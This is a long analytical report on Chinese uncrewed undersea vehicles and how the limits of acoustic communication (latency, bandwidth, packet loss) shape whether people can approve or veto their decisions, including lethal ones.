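# Underwater communication limits and autonomy in Chinese undersea vehicles

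## Undersea vehicles, China's fleet and the meaning of autonomy

An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) is any underwater craft without people aboard, whether a person steers it remotely or it acts on its own. Oceanographers use UUVs to map the seabed and sample the water. Navies use them to hunt for mines, gather intelligence and, in some newer designs, carry weapons. Over the past decade China has moved from small research craft to uncrewed submarines longer than any other country is known to have built. How much a UUV acts on its own depends partly on how well its operators can communicate with it.

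The pilot of an aerial drone receives live video and sends commands by radio with little delay. Seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance. Sound travels farther underwater, but it is slow and carries little data, so an operator can't steer a submerged vehicle by live video unless it is connected by cable.

### Kinds of vehicle

A pilot on a ship steers a remotely operated vehicle through a cable for the whole dive, so the vehicle can go no farther than the cable allows. China's work on undersea vehicles started with this type. The Shenyang Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, developed the country's first, the HR-01, in 1981, according to a 2021 survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

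The simplest vehicle without a cable is pre-programmed. Engineers load a route, depths and speeds before launch, and the vehicle follows these instructions step by step.

Gliders do not need a propeller. They change their buoyancy to sink and rise, and their wings turn part of that vertical movement into forward movement along a sawtooth path. *Review of multidisciplinary design optimization and development for large-scale UUVs* (Yan, Zhang and Xu, 2026), a survey from Harbin Engineering University, gives their usual speed as about one knot, with voyages of several months and thousands of kilometres. Gliders surface periodically to send their data, so regular contact is part of the design. CSET points out that this is also a weakness, because a glider is exposed at the surface. Indonesian fishermen have been pulling Chinese gliders out of the water since 2018.

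An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) carries out its task without an operator continuously steering it. The term is broad enough to cover both vehicles that follow a list of waypoints and vehicles that rewrite the list during the task.

Extra-large UUVs (XLUUVs) are defined by their size. They are as big as a small submarine and are built for long voyages and heavy payloads. The American example, Boeing's Orca, is about 26 metres long, carries eight tonnes of payload and can travel 6,500 nautical miles at three knots, which takes about ninety days. Yan and colleagues cite poor underwater communication as one reason the Orca is better suited to hidden deployment in advance than to fast manoeuvre.

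### What China has shown

The People's Liberation Army's 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* treats the deep sea as a new arena of conflict, according to CSIS's *Building Undersea Power*. The Chinese navy discloses little about its undersea vehicles. The official record consists mostly of parades, hull markings and a few lines of television commentary, and outsiders work out the rest from photographs. For this reason, Horowitz (2026) calls his conclusions tentative in *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission. Many outside accounts also rely on one analyst, H I Sutton, who runs the website Covert Shores and writes for Naval News, so several articles that agree about a craft may all rest on his reading of the same satellite image.

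China displayed two **HSU001** vehicles in its 2019 National Day parade. The Diplomat's *China Enters the UUV Fray* (2019) put the length at about seven metres, called the vehicle "large" and inferred a covert military role. Horowitz gives the length as five metres, and Yan and colleagues class the vehicle as medium. CSET noted sonar arrays along the sides and a magnetic anomaly detector, which senses the disturbance that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, but saw no mine rails or other weapons. Horowitz thinks it could perhaps lay a few mines, though nobody has confirmed that it is armed.

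The HSU100 and AJX002 made their official debut in the Beijing parade of 3 September 2025. Domino Theory's *Are China's New Underwater Drones the Future of Naval Warfare* reports two HSU100s at the head of what a state television commentator called the "unmanned maritime combat formation", and four of the slimmer AJX002s at the rear. The official voice-over, transcribed by by78 and paullaotzu in the defence forum thread *Chinese Unmanned Underwater Vehicles (UUV)*, lists new UUVs, surface craft and "unmanned mine-laying systems". It credits the formation as a whole with covert laying for blockade, autonomous detection and identification, and networked swarm attack.

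An official source claims mine-laying and attack roles for this group of vehicles, but the quoted lines do not match roles to names. The forum poster concluded that the AJX002 is the mine-layer, which is plausible. Naval News' *China's New Giant Underwater Drone Increases Naval Mine Threat Around Taiwan* reached the same conclusion and pointed to a payload labelled AQS003A shown in the parade, but could not determine whether it was a mine that releases a torpedo or one that rises by rocket. China has not confirmed a particular weapon for either vehicle.

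The dimensions are estimates too. Covert Shores' *China Is About To Go Public On Its Massive XLUUV Programme* estimates the AJX002's size from the tank transporter that towed it in rehearsals, which is a known model. Horowitz gives its length as 17 metres in one passage and 18 to 20 in another, and derives a range of at least 1,000 nautical miles from size alone. He infers that the HSU100 has an emphasis on surveillance because it has a wider body, X-shaped rudders and two retractable masts.

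Torpedoes have appeared more openly on an export model, the UUV-300, which the Chinese company Poly Technologies exhibited in Kuala Lumpur in 2024. The vehicle is 11.5 metres long, with a claimed range of 450 nautical miles and the capacity to launch one or more torpedoes. Horowitz found no notable coverage of it since, and an exhibit at an arms fair is weak evidence of what the Chinese navy operates.

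### What analysts have found in satellite images

China has not officially acknowledged its largest uncrewed submarines. Sutton (2026), in *China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership*, describes two types, 35 and 45 metres long, under test off Hainan in the South China Sea. Floating docks house them in port and carry them out to sea. In September 2026 he reported a ship under construction in Shanghai with a stern dock open to the water below, a cradle that twelve arms lower beneath the hull, and a hangar with room for perhaps four of the craft. He identifies it as a mothership, arguing that a research vessel would hardly need so large an internal hangar. A month later Rogoway (2026), in *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges*, reported a smaller version from Guangzhou Shipyard International. If both ships are motherships, China is building ships to support these submarines in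 regular use, which is a stronger sign of commitment than another prototype would be. The submarines' weapons and degree of autonomy remain unknown, though Covert Shores' *Chinese Navy (PLAN) Extra-Large & Extra-Extra-Large Underwater Vehicles* expects China to arm its large UUVs soon.

Sources differ on which XLUUVs appeared in the 2025 parade and how many types China has. Horowitz writes that at least one of the giant craft, which he estimates at about 40 metres long, was in the parade, whereas Domino Theory compares the XLUUVs shown there to an articulated lorry. The parade craft were almost certainly the smaller designs. Army Recognition's *China to reinforce naval pressure over Taiwan Strait* reports up to six XLUUV types under test, and NSPC Batten's *Uncrewed and Undersea* reports at least five in service or development.

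In late October 2026, Sutton (2026), in *China's New Trimaran Submarine*, described a submersible with three hulls and room for about 16 missiles. According to Chip.pl's *Chiny budują okręt podwodny, jakiego nikt wcześniej nie próbował* (2026), which draws on his analysis, it is about 65 metres long and appears to be on trial near Huludao, on the Bohai Sea. The missile tubes lie flat inside the central hull, so the craft would probably have to surface and raise them before firing. It may be uncrewed, but the evidence is indirect. Weapons take up much of the internal space, and the open steering position might serve only for manoeuvring in harbour. Indian Defense News' *China's Mysterious '18-Missile Submarine' Could Give The U.S. Navy A Pacific Nightmare* (2026) notes that nobody has verified its armament, doctrine or level of autonomy. If this analysis is right, the craft would be at the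 surface and within reach of radio when it attacked, so lack of contact would be a poor reason for leaving the decision to fire to the machine.

China's next big display of equipment is Airshow China in December 2026. The organisers have promised debuts of "major combat equipment", but a defence ministry spokesman gave no details when asked in October what would appear (Global Times, *Chinese Defense Ministry responds to media report*).

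### The developers

State institutes lead the work, and universities supply much of the research. Yan and colleagues describe the institutes of China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC) as central, covering overall design, pressure-resistant structures and deep-sea detection. CSET describes several of them under their former parent, China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation, which merged into CSSC in 2019. The 701 Institute developed the Haishen 6000, a prototype about 7.6 metres long that can reportedly dive to 6,000 metres, and the 702 Institute developed a glider. The 710 Institute makes both sea mines and UUVs, and its researchers have recommended using UUVs to lay mines.

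The Shenyang Institute of Automation specializes in the vehicle's own control, which covers long-distance navigation, route planning and sensing of the surroundings. Its craft include the Sea Wing glider and the Qianlong series of AUVs. Harbin Engineering University began its "Smart Water" AUVs in 1991 and works on matching propellers to hulls, on noise and on sea trials. Northwestern Polytechnical University, in Xi'an, studies unusual hull layouts and the flow of water around fast vehicles. Yan and colleagues work at Harbin, so their praise of its strengths should be discounted somewhat. Their review does not link any of the three paraded vehicles to a particular institute.

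### Automation, autonomy and delegation

A hypothetical patrol makes it easier to discuss what any of these craft decides alone. An XLUUV carrying torpedoes travels for two days to a strait, runs back and forth along a line across it for ten days while listening for submarines, and then returns.

Much of this needs only automation, meaning that engineers fix the responses in advance and the same readings always produce the same response. The vehicle holds its depth, turns at each end of the line and surfaces if a sensor detects a leak.

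Autonomy begins when the vehicle has to choose a course of action in a situation nobody specified in advance. On the fourth day, fishing nets block part of the line, and a strong current is draining the battery faster than planned. The software weighs coverage against energy and chooses a shorter line. The boundary is not sharp, because a long enough list of fixed rules can look a lot like judgement.

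Delegation means giving the machine authority to take a stated decision without asking first. If the sonar picks up a probable submarine on the sixth day, the software may be able to follow it, but the commander's orders determine whether the vehicle may leave its line. A moored sea mine has almost no autonomy, yet whoever lays it has delegated to it the decision to explode under a particular ship. If the AJX002 is a mine-layer, it may only follow a route and release its mines at set coordinates, and the lethal decision would then be delegated to the mines.

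Three common phrases describe a person's role in such a decision. Suppose the vehicle has classified its contact as hostile and has a torpedo ready.

- With a human *in* the loop, it must report and wait for approval. If no answer comes, it does not fire.
- With a human *on* the loop, it announces the attack and proceeds unless someone stops it. The person needs a working link for the whole interval. If the link has failed and the vehicle treats silence as consent, the supervision exists only on paper.
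- With a human *out of* the loop, it fires on its own classification, and nobody can approve or stop the shot.

One patrol can combine all three, with nobody supervising depth-keeping, a person able to veto route changes, and a person who must approve any shot. Calling a whole vehicle "out of the loop" therefore conveys very little unless the decision is specified. Yan and colleagues, for instance, use the Chinese equivalent, "human not in the loop", to describe power supplies that must run untended for months. Discussing Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon, they call automatic attack a worldwide safety and ethical concern, and ask for firmer control and clear responsibility.

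### The observe-orient-decide-act cycle

Chinese engineers often describe the problem using a scheme from the American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd, who divided combat into a repeating cycle: observe, orient, decide, act. On the hypothetical patrol, the vehicle observes when its sonar records a faint hum. It orients when it relates the hum to its estimate of where it is and what is nearby. It then decides whether to ignore the contact, follow it or report it, and acts by turning, transmitting or firing.

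With an aerial drone, people on the ground can do the orienting and deciding, because the aircraft sends them pictures and receives their orders. A submerged vehicle would have to do both over a link that may be slow or unavailable. Either the cycle stops until contact returns, or the vehicle does the orienting and deciding itself.

Moving decisions aboard the vehicle is hard because water degrades its sensing as well as its communications. Yan and colleagues call these conditions a "weak observation-communication environment" (弱观测-通信环境). Cameras see only a short way, and sonar is limited in accuracy and speed. Satellite navigation does not work under water, so the vehicle estimates its position from its own movements. The error grows with time, and correcting it can make the vehicle less quiet. By the eighth day of the patrol, the vehicle's estimate of its own position may be unreliable,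 which makes its estimate of the contact's position equally unreliable. The onboard software must make decisions using this poor information and limited computing power.

Their estimate of present ability is modest. Artificial intelligence already handles route planning, obstacle avoidance and formation-keeping in several UUVs, at levels five to six on the nine-level technology readiness scale, roughly the stage of prototypes that work in realistic trials. They warn that in contests against an opponent, learning algorithms may produce decisions that people cannot explain. They describe Chinese autonomy as tied to particular tasks, such as avoiding obstacles or reconnaissance, and rate American autonomy higher.

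The parade commentary described "autonomous" patrols and swarm attacks, which suggests something far more advanced. A published review may well leave out classified work, and parade scriptwriters have every reason to exaggerate what the equipment can do. For the large vehicles now approaching practical use, Yan and colleagues class the remaining difficulties as problems of highly reliable automation, which requires machinery and software that keep working for months with nobody there to repair them.

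## What an acoustic link can carry, how fast and how reliably

An acoustic modem sends and receives data under water as sound. It encodes bits as changes in a tone, which a transducer turns into pressure waves, and a modem at the other end tries to recover the bits. The data rate is the number of bits the link delivers each second. The latency is the time between sending a message and its arrival.

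Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, roughly 200,000 times slower than radio travels through air. A message takes two thirds of a second to travel a kilometre and more than a minute to travel 100 kilometres. Better equipment cannot shorten this delay, but it can raise the data rate, which depends on how much of the signal survives the journey and how well the receiver can decode what arrives.

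### Spreading and absorption

Sound weakens as it travels because its energy spreads over a larger area and the water turns some of it into heat. In deep open water the sound spreads as a sphere, so doubling the distance cuts the intensity to a quarter. In shallow water the surface and the seabed confine the sound, so spreading weakens it more gradually.

Engineers express the total loss in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB means a tenfold loss of power. For a range of $r$ kilometres and a frequency of $f$ kilohertz, measured against the level one metre from the source, it is approximately

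$$\text{loss} = 10\,\sigma \log_{10}(1000\,r) + r\,\alpha(f)$$

The spreading factor $\sigma$ is 2 for a sphere and 1 for sound fully confined between surface and seabed. Simulations of coastal water often use a value in between. The absorption $\alpha(f)$, in dB per kilometre, usually comes from Thorp's formula, an empirical fit. *Semantic Communication based on Large Language Model for Underwater Image Transmission* (2024), a paper on squeezing pictures through acoustic links, gives it as

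$$\alpha(f) = \frac{0.11 f^2}{1+f^2} + \frac{44 f^2}{4100+f^2} + 2.75\times10^{-4} f^2 + 0.003$$

Absorption is about 0.07 dB per kilometre at 1 kHz, 1.2 dB at 10 kHz and 34 dB at 100 kHz. Over ten kilometres, absorption alone weakens the signal by 0.7 dB, 12 dB and 340 dB respectively. A loss of 12 dB is tolerable, but a loss of 340 dB leaves no detectable signal, so a 100 kHz link over that distance is physically impossible.

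### Why bandwidth shrinks with range

A link's bandwidth is the range of frequencies it can use, and a wider band carries more bits. Absorption limits the highest usable frequency, which falls as the link gets longer. The combined noise from turbulence, ships, waves and the thermal motion of the water is loudest at low frequencies, which makes them unattractive too. In a common model of ocean noise, the level falls by 17 dB for every tenfold rise in frequency.

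Combining that slope with Thorp's formula gives a rough best frequency for each distance: about 20 kHz at 1 km, 6 kHz at 10 km and 1 kHz at 100 km. *Capacity Scaling Laws for Underwater Networks* (2009) finds the same pattern with a fuller noise model. The frequencies used in real experiments follow it too. *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (Li, Chitre and colleagues, 2026) collects recordings from sea trials around the world, which used 13 kHz for links of 3 to 7 km, 6 kHz for one of 14 km, and 75 Hz for one that crossed 3,250 km of the Pacific.

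A band centred on a low frequency is also narrow. *An overview of underwater acoustic communications* (Jia and Huang, 2014), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, says that a link has several hundred kilohertz of bandwidth over tens of metres, but less than one kilohertz over tens of kilometres to 100 km. Moving to a higher frequency provides more bandwidth but shortens the range. *Wideband Ultrasonic Acoustic Underwater Channels* (2024), which reports measurements between 32 and 128 kHz in shallow Mediterranean water, notes that the channel also changes faster at higher frequencies, so a receiver has less time to estimate its behaviour.

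Underwater noise varies from place to place in character as well as loudness. In most of the recordings that Li and colleagues collected, the noise is a steady hiss, which receivers handle fairly well. Their Singapore recordings contain sharp impulses, which they note are common in warm, shallow water because of snapping shrimp. Parts of the South China Sea are also warm and shallow, so a modem tuned in a northern test area may perform worse there.

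### Echoes and movement

Multipath is the arrival of one signal by several routes at different times, because sound reflects and bends as it travels. In a shallow sea, one copy may travel directly, another may reflect off the surface, and others may bounce several times. On one link off Rhode Island, in about 100 metres of water, Li and colleagues found that the strong copies arrived over about 7 milliseconds and the faint ones over about 17. The transmitter was sending nearly 5,000 symbols per second, where a symbol is a unit of the signal that carries one or more bits. Strong copies of each symbol therefore overlapped with more than 30 of the symbols that followed, and faint copies with about 80. Jia and Huang show similarly complex arrivals over 1 km in the East China Sea and 4 km in the Bohai Sea. The pattern can also change during a message.

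A vertical link has far fewer echoes than a horizontal one in shallow water. Li and colleagues describe an 8.7 km link from the Mariana Trench up to a ship as benign. Having fewer echoes helps explain how China's crewed submersible Jiaolong could exchange text, speech and pictures with its ship in real time. Results from vertical links are therefore a poor guide to what a vehicle could send horizontally along a shallow coast.

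Movement adds the Doppler effect, the change in pitch heard when a siren passes. The shift depends on the ratio of the vehicle's speed to the signal's, so it is much larger for sound than for radio. Jia and Huang calculate a shift of about 1% for two underwater craft with a closing speed of 15 metres per second. A radio signal from an aircraft flying at the speed of sound shifts by only about 0.0001%.

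Doppler shift affects slow vehicles too. The transmitter off Rhode Island moved at about 1.4 metres per second, close to the three-knot cruising speed of Boeing's Orca. That speed shifts a 13 kHz tone by about 12 Hz. Over a one-minute transmission, the path length also changes by 84 metres, which moves the arrival time by 56 milliseconds, several times the spread of the strong echoes. The receiver has to stretch or compress the received signal continuously to stay synchronised with it. Li and colleagues do this by computer after the transmission, but a modem on a vehicle has to do it as the signal arrives.

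Jia and Huang note that wind-roughened water also changes the strength of surface reflections from one second to the next. In an experiment off Hawaii, described in Li and colleagues' collection, fluctuations over a few seconds to several tens of seconds made reception less reliable. In principle, the receiver could report on conditions so that the sender can adjust its power and signalling. Over 30 km, though, the report arrives 40 seconds after the sender transmitted the sound it describes, and conditions may have changed by then. *Transmit Beamforming for High-Rate Underwater Acoustic Communications* (2026), which steers the transmitted sound by angle, reports promising results even with long feedback delays, so old reports can sometimes still be useful.

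### Shadow zones and dropouts

The speed of sound varies with temperature, salinity and pressure, and sound bends towards water where it travels more slowly. A layer where the speed is lowest can trap sound and carry it a long way. Other depths may lie in a shadow zone, which little sound reaches even at short range, so a vehicle can lose contact by changing depth.

*Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Cosimo, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial off La Spezia, Italy, that gives an idea of how unreliable an ordinary link can be. The trial used small AUVs fitted with commercial modems in about 108 metres of water. One vehicle sent another bursts of 100 packets of 64 bytes each. The sender then moved to the depth where the leading vehicle had measured the slowest sound, about 14 to 16 metres, and sent another 100 packets.

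| Starting distance | Packets received at the original depths | Packets received at the calculated depth |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 98 | 59 |
| 265 m | 78 | 35 |
| 960 m | 9 | 15 |
| 1,030 m | 15 | 17 |

Cosimo and colleagues conclude that the change of depth helps at around a kilometre and makes no appreciable difference at shorter range. But their counts at shorter range fell by about half, which looks appreciable. Other things that varied probably explain the drop. Reception was best with the vehicles stern to stern and worst bow to bow, and the team did not control headings or correct for drift. They sent only one burst per condition, so the small gains near a kilometre could be chance.

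In their simulation of the same water, the change of depth removed over 95% of packet errors at 1,000 metres. In the sea, more than 80% of packets still failed to arrive. Much of the research on underwater networks relies on simulation, so good results reported without a sea trial may also be too optimistic.

### Why modems take turns

Most acoustic modems are half-duplex, meaning that they can't send and receive at once, because an incoming signal is usually far quieter than the modem's own transmission. By the formula above, a 10 kHz signal that has spread spherically over 10 km arrives about 92 dB weaker than it started, with less than a billionth of its original power. A modem transmitting at similar strength would have to detect that signal over its own. Sending and receiving in separate bands would help, but there is little bandwidth to divide.

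While a vehicle is sending a long message, it cannot receive an order to stop what it is doing. To receive one, it has to pause at intervals and listen, which makes the message take even longer to send. The modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) also need about five seconds between transmissions.

Equipment also adds delay beyond the sound's travel time. In the Italian trial, sound took 0.64 seconds to travel 960 metres, but Cosimo and colleagues measured about 1.5 seconds from one vehicle's software to the other's. Equipment can therefore cause more than half of the latency at short range, though at 30 km nearly all of it is travel time.

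### Non-coherent and coherent modulation

Modulation is how a modem represents bits as sound. In a non-coherent scheme such as frequency-shift keying, one tone stands for 0 and another for 1. The receiver measures the energy at each tone and picks the stronger. It doesn't have to track exactly where each wave is in its cycle, so the scheme tolerates a changing channel and is simple to build.

Such a modem is slow because, as Jia and Huang explain, it leaves a gap after each symbol for the echoes to die away. With the 17 milliseconds of echoes measured off Rhode Island, a modem sending one bit at a time could not exceed about 60 bits per second. Using many tones in parallel raises the rate, but the gaps still waste much of the channel's capacity.

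A coherent scheme such as phase-shift keying encodes bits in a wave's phase, the point in its cycle at which it arrives. Two possible phases carry one bit per symbol, eight carry three and sixteen carry four. With more phases, the gaps between them are smaller, so it takes less noise to make the receiver mistake one for its neighbour. The receiver also has to track small changes in the length of the sound's path. A 13 kHz sound wave in water is under 12 centimetres long, so with two phases, an uncorrected change of 6 centimetres in the path turns every 1 into a 0.

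According to Jia and Huang, engineers at first doubted that phase-shift keying could work under water. That changed in the early 1990s with receivers that estimate the echo pattern from a known training sequence, cancel most of the echoes and track the phase. Another coherent approach, orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing, splits the band into many slow subchannels. Slow symbols suffer less from echoes, but the method is sensitive to frequency errors caused by Doppler. Jia and Huang reproduce a picture received over 7 km by this method in a sea trial.

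Existing equipment varies widely in how much speed it gives up for reliability. The modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready* send 100 bits per second in a band 10 kHz wide. Busacca, Panebianco and Sun (2026), in *Adaptive Underwater Acoustic Communications with Limited Feedback*, simulate nodes at most 357 metres apart that send 4,800 bits per second in 4.2 kHz, which is more than a hundred times the data rate per hertz. Jia and Huang saw a similar division in the field between slow, highly reliable links for commands and short messages and fast, short-range links for speech and pictures.

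### Typical data rates

Published data rates for similar distances can differ a thousandfold, mostly because they measure different things. A manufacturer's maximum is what a modem can reach in good water. *Above and Below* (2026), a paper on mapping with teams of robots, cites up to 62.5 kbit/s for commercial modems. A trial record may depend on a large receiving array and a favourable path. *Development and the State of the Art in Underwater Acoustic Communication*, a Chinese review, therefore discusses the limits of research trials and commercial systems separately.

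*An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026) provides the most useful figure for dependable service. Its node, tested in several lakes and coastal waters, sends 1 kbit/s in packets of up to 200 bytes and has a stable maximum range of 5.5 km. In *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN*, Xu, Lou and Alouini (2026) give 1 to 10 kbit/s as typical of acoustic links and say the links can span tens of kilometres.

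*State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives higher rates: up to 100 kbit/s within a kilometre, about 10 kbit/s from 5 to 100 km, and at most 1 kbit/s beyond that. The 10 kbit/s figure can't hold across its whole range. If less than 1 kHz of bandwidth remains near 100 km, that rate would require more than 10 bits per second per hertz, roughly nine times what Busacca and colleagues assume over a few hundred metres.

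The table separates these kinds of evidence. The estimates for dependable service at 10 and 100 km are inferences from the available bandwidth and field equipment's conservative use of it.

| Distance | Dependable service | Typical rate or ceiling in surveys | Trials and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 km | About 1 kbit/s in field tests | Up to 100 kbit/s | 6.5 kbit/s test signal, 12 hydrophones |
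| About 10 km | Perhaps 1 kbit/s or less (estimate) | 1–10 kbit/s | 8 kbit/s test signal at 14 km, 24 hydrophones; about 60 kbit/s on a vertical path |
| About 100 km | Perhaps 100 bit/s (estimate) | 1 kbit/s at most | 37.5 bit/s at 3,250 km, 20 hydrophones |

The entries in the last column need some care. The two test signals come from Li and colleagues' library. They carried a sequence the receiver already knew, so they show only that sound modulated at that speed arrived in usable form, not that the link could deliver an unknown message. The vertical figure derives from a 2021 Japanese record, cited in *Transmit Beamforming*, for data rate multiplied by distance. The record was over 600 kbit/s·km, which is equivalent to 60 kbit/s over 10 km.

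The trans-Pacific record appears in *Mean-Field-Type Game Theory with Rosenblatt Noise* (2025). The receiver was evidently the one Li and colleagues describe, a moored line of 20 hydrophones at depths of 900 to 1,600 metres. No UUV could carry such a receiver, so the record shows that a vehicle with a powerful enough source might report home across an ocean, but not that it could receive a reply. The sound would take about 36 minutes to cross.

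Even the cautious entries are for a working link. In the Italian trial, sending 100 packets of 64 bytes took about eight and a half minutes, or roughly 100 bits per second. The rate was this low partly because the vehicles and a surface buoy took turns on the channel. At a range of about a kilometre, only 9 to 17 of the 100 packets arrived, which reduced the useful rate to about 9 to 17 bits per second.

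### A worked example at 30 kilometres

Suppose the vehicle on the hypothetical patrol detects a probable submarine and needs permission to attack from someone aboard a ship 30 km away. Sound travels through seawater at 1,500 metres per second, so each message takes 20 seconds to arrive. The link carries 1 kbit/s.

At 1,000 bits per second, the vehicle could send a 100-byte (800-bit) contact report in 0.8 seconds. The report could hold the time, a position, a course and speed, and the software's classification with its confidence. A 100-kilobyte (800,000-bit) sonar image would take 800 seconds, or over 13 minutes.

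A target moving at 10 metres per second, about 19 knots, covers some 400 metres during a question and answer without the image. If the image is sent first, the exchange takes about 840 seconds and the target covers 8.4 km. If the target is free to turn, it could then be anywhere in a circle of about 220 square kilometres, compared with half a square kilometre after the shorter exchange.

| Data rate | Time to send the report | Target's movement, report only | Time to send the image | Target's movement, image first |
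|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bit/s | 8 s | 480 m | 8,000 s | 80 km |
| 1 kbit/s | 0.8 s | 408 m | 800 s | 8.4 km |
| 10 kbit/s | 0.08 s | 401 m | 80 s | 1.2 km |

The data rate hardly affects how long the short exchange takes, because most of that time is the 40 seconds the signals spend travelling. The time needed to send the image depends almost entirely on the data rate. A link may therefore be fast enough for a short approval but too slow for the evidence behind it. The person can then answer yes or no in time, but only by relying on the vehicle's own description of what it has found.

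*A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha et al., 2026) argues that a submerged vehicle must make its planning and control decisions on board because data rates are low and latency is high. This is plainly right for avoiding a fishing net, since 40 seconds is far too long to wait. If a decision can wait 40 seconds, whether it must be made on board depends on how much a person would need to see to make it.

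During the 2014 search for the airliner MH370, the American AUV Bluefin-21 scanned the seabed with sonar but could not transmit the images while submerged. Jia and Huang write that analysts had to wait for it to surface because the acoustic link was too slow.

A vehicle could send something smaller than a full image but more detailed than a bare report. A picture cut down to 5 kilobytes would take 40 seconds to send in the example, and the target would move 800 metres before the answer came. Xu and colleagues propose refining data in stages, from raw measurements to features and then to events, so that each link carries only what it can handle. *Above and Below* keeps only the sonar returns that stand out from the background and packs them into rectangles, which reduces average traffic to between 0.95 and 3.4 kbit/s. In two of its three test environments, the traffic would still exceed the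 capacity of the link in the example. The purpose was to let robots build a shared map, and the mapping results do not show whether a person could tell a submarine from a wreck using such a summary.

The example assumes that the person decides instantly, although the target would move another 600 metres during a minute's thought. It ignores addressing, error correction and the time a modem needs to switch between sending and receiving. It also assumes that somebody with authority is within 30 km, and that it is acceptable for the vehicle to make noise for 13 minutes, although an opponent might hear it.

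Above all, this estimate assumes that the link works at 30 km. Xu and colleagues' typical figures allow for 1 kbit/s at that distance, but the field-tested node with the same data rate is stable only up to 5.5 km. Packet loss also affects the image far more than the report. The image needs 500 packets of 200 bytes, and even if each had a 98% chance of arriving, the chance of all 500 arriving at the first attempt would be about one in 24,000. Each further request and reply to recover missing packets would add another 40 seconds.

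The short report can fail too. Suppose only 15% of packets arrive, as in the worse conditions near La Spezia. (This is only an illustration, because a modem built for 30 km would use lower frequencies and more power.) If the vehicle waited for a reply before each new attempt, it would need about 44 attempts on average, because both the report and the reply have to get through. That would take half an hour, during which the target would travel 18 km. Sending ten copies in a row would take only eight seconds and give an 80% chance that at least one arrives, if the losses are independent. Often they are not, because one fade can outlast all ten copies, and a vehicle in a shadow zone may have to change depth before any copy gets through.

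## Chinese research on underwater acoustic communication and networks

China started developing underwater communication late. Its engineers built analogue communication sonars in the 1970s and worked out the principles of digital links in the 1980s, according to Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *Development of Underwater Wireless Communication Equipment Technology*, a study from the China Ship Scientific Research Center (CSSC's 702 Institute). They write that China can now develop its own acoustic modems, from theory to test models, and that this equipment has passed many lake and sea trials.

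### Who does the work and who pays

The Institute of Acoustics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences built the modems for China's crewed research submersibles. Harbin Engineering University has made equipment with all the main kinds of modulation, and Northwestern Polytechnical University concentrates on coherent methods. Qu Fengzhong's team at Zhejiang University corrects for Doppler shift and has tried to make a modem small enough for underwater robots, as China Daily's *Chinese underwater acoustic communication machine achieves long distance transmission* reports. Xiamen University has a Ministry of Education laboratory for acoustic communication, and a group at Jilin University studies how nodes share a channel.

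CSSC's 715 Institute also develops acoustic equipment, and the Naval Submarine Academy in Qingdao has tested communication between gliders. Liu and colleagues name three companies in the field, in Shenzhen, Suzhou and Beijing, but say that firms take little part overall because the investment is large, development is slow and there are few customers. They recommend a venture fund and a shared test facility.

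These groups mostly acknowledge grants from civilian programmes. At Xiamen, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2001) credited the 863 programme (a state fund for high technology) and a provincial foundation with supporting their speech, picture and data systems in *基于水声的水下无线通信研究*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) lists the 863 programme, the National Key Research and Development Program and the National Natural Science Foundation among the backers of one of its submersible trials. Zhu and Wu write in *Development of Underwater Acoustic Communication Technology* (published in 2019 and again on a preprint server in 2023) that state support had grown over the previous fifteen years. Such acknowledgements would not reveal what the navy spends on its own equipment.

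### From crewed submersibles to uncrewed vehicles

Chinese engineers had to meet demanding communication requirements for crewed submersibles, although sound travels fairly easily along the steep path up to the ship. Liu and colleagues report that Jiaolong's modem reached 10 kbit/s in sea trials, with about one wrong bit in 1,000 in the 5,000-metre trials and one in 10,000 in the 7,000-metre trials.

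The difference between those two error rates matters even for a short message. If errors occur at random and the modem does no further correction, the 800-bit contact report from the hypothetical patrol would arrive intact 45% of the time at the higher rate and 92% of the time at the lower one. An 800,000-bit sonar image would contain about 80 wrong bits even at the lower rate.

The Institute of Acoustics later fitted a receiving array to the support ship of another submersible, Shenhai Yongshi. Error correction across frames allowed the team to receive error-free colour pictures, each in under 45 seconds. For Fendouzhe, which can reach the deepest parts of the ocean, Chinese engineers sent pictures, data and commands over a slanting path of 12.8 km.

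*Design and Trial of the Full-depth High Rate Underwater Acoustic Communication Modem* describes the hardware for such a link. The transmitter draws 200 watts of electrical power, and the receiver combines the signals from three hydrophones. The modem sends 6 kbit/s over distances of up to 12 km, and the team tested it at a depth of 10,500 metres.

Harbin Engineering University moved the technique to Wukong, an uncrewed underwater vehicle built for full ocean depth. The university's modem achieved 2 kbit/s over 15 km in the Mariana Trench, which Liu and colleagues call internationally advanced. The product of rate and distance is 30 kbit/s·km, compared with more than 600 for the Japanese record of 2021. The comparison is a little unfair because the Harbin modem had to fit inside the vehicle.

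### Longer and more level paths

Results for roughly horizontal links are more relevant to an armed UUV on patrol. Northwestern Polytechnical University sent data without errors across 10.8 km of the Danjiangkou reservoir at 3 and 4.5 kbit/s. The reservoir holds fresh water, which absorbs far less sound than seawater because dissolved salts cause most of the absorption at sea. At 10 kHz, a signal travelling the same distance at sea would lose about 13 dB more, so it would need about twenty times the transmit power to compensate.

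Zhejiang University announced in 2022 that its modem had reached 14 km at a high data rate. *Review of Underwater Acoustic Communication and Network Technology* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Harbin Engineering University, cites the announcement. In January 2024, another team tested a newer type of modulation, OTFS, at sea off Guishan Island. OTFS represents data by delay and Doppler shift to cope better with movement. *Field experiments of OTFS based underwater acoustic communication* reports fewer bit errors than with the standard multicarrier method.

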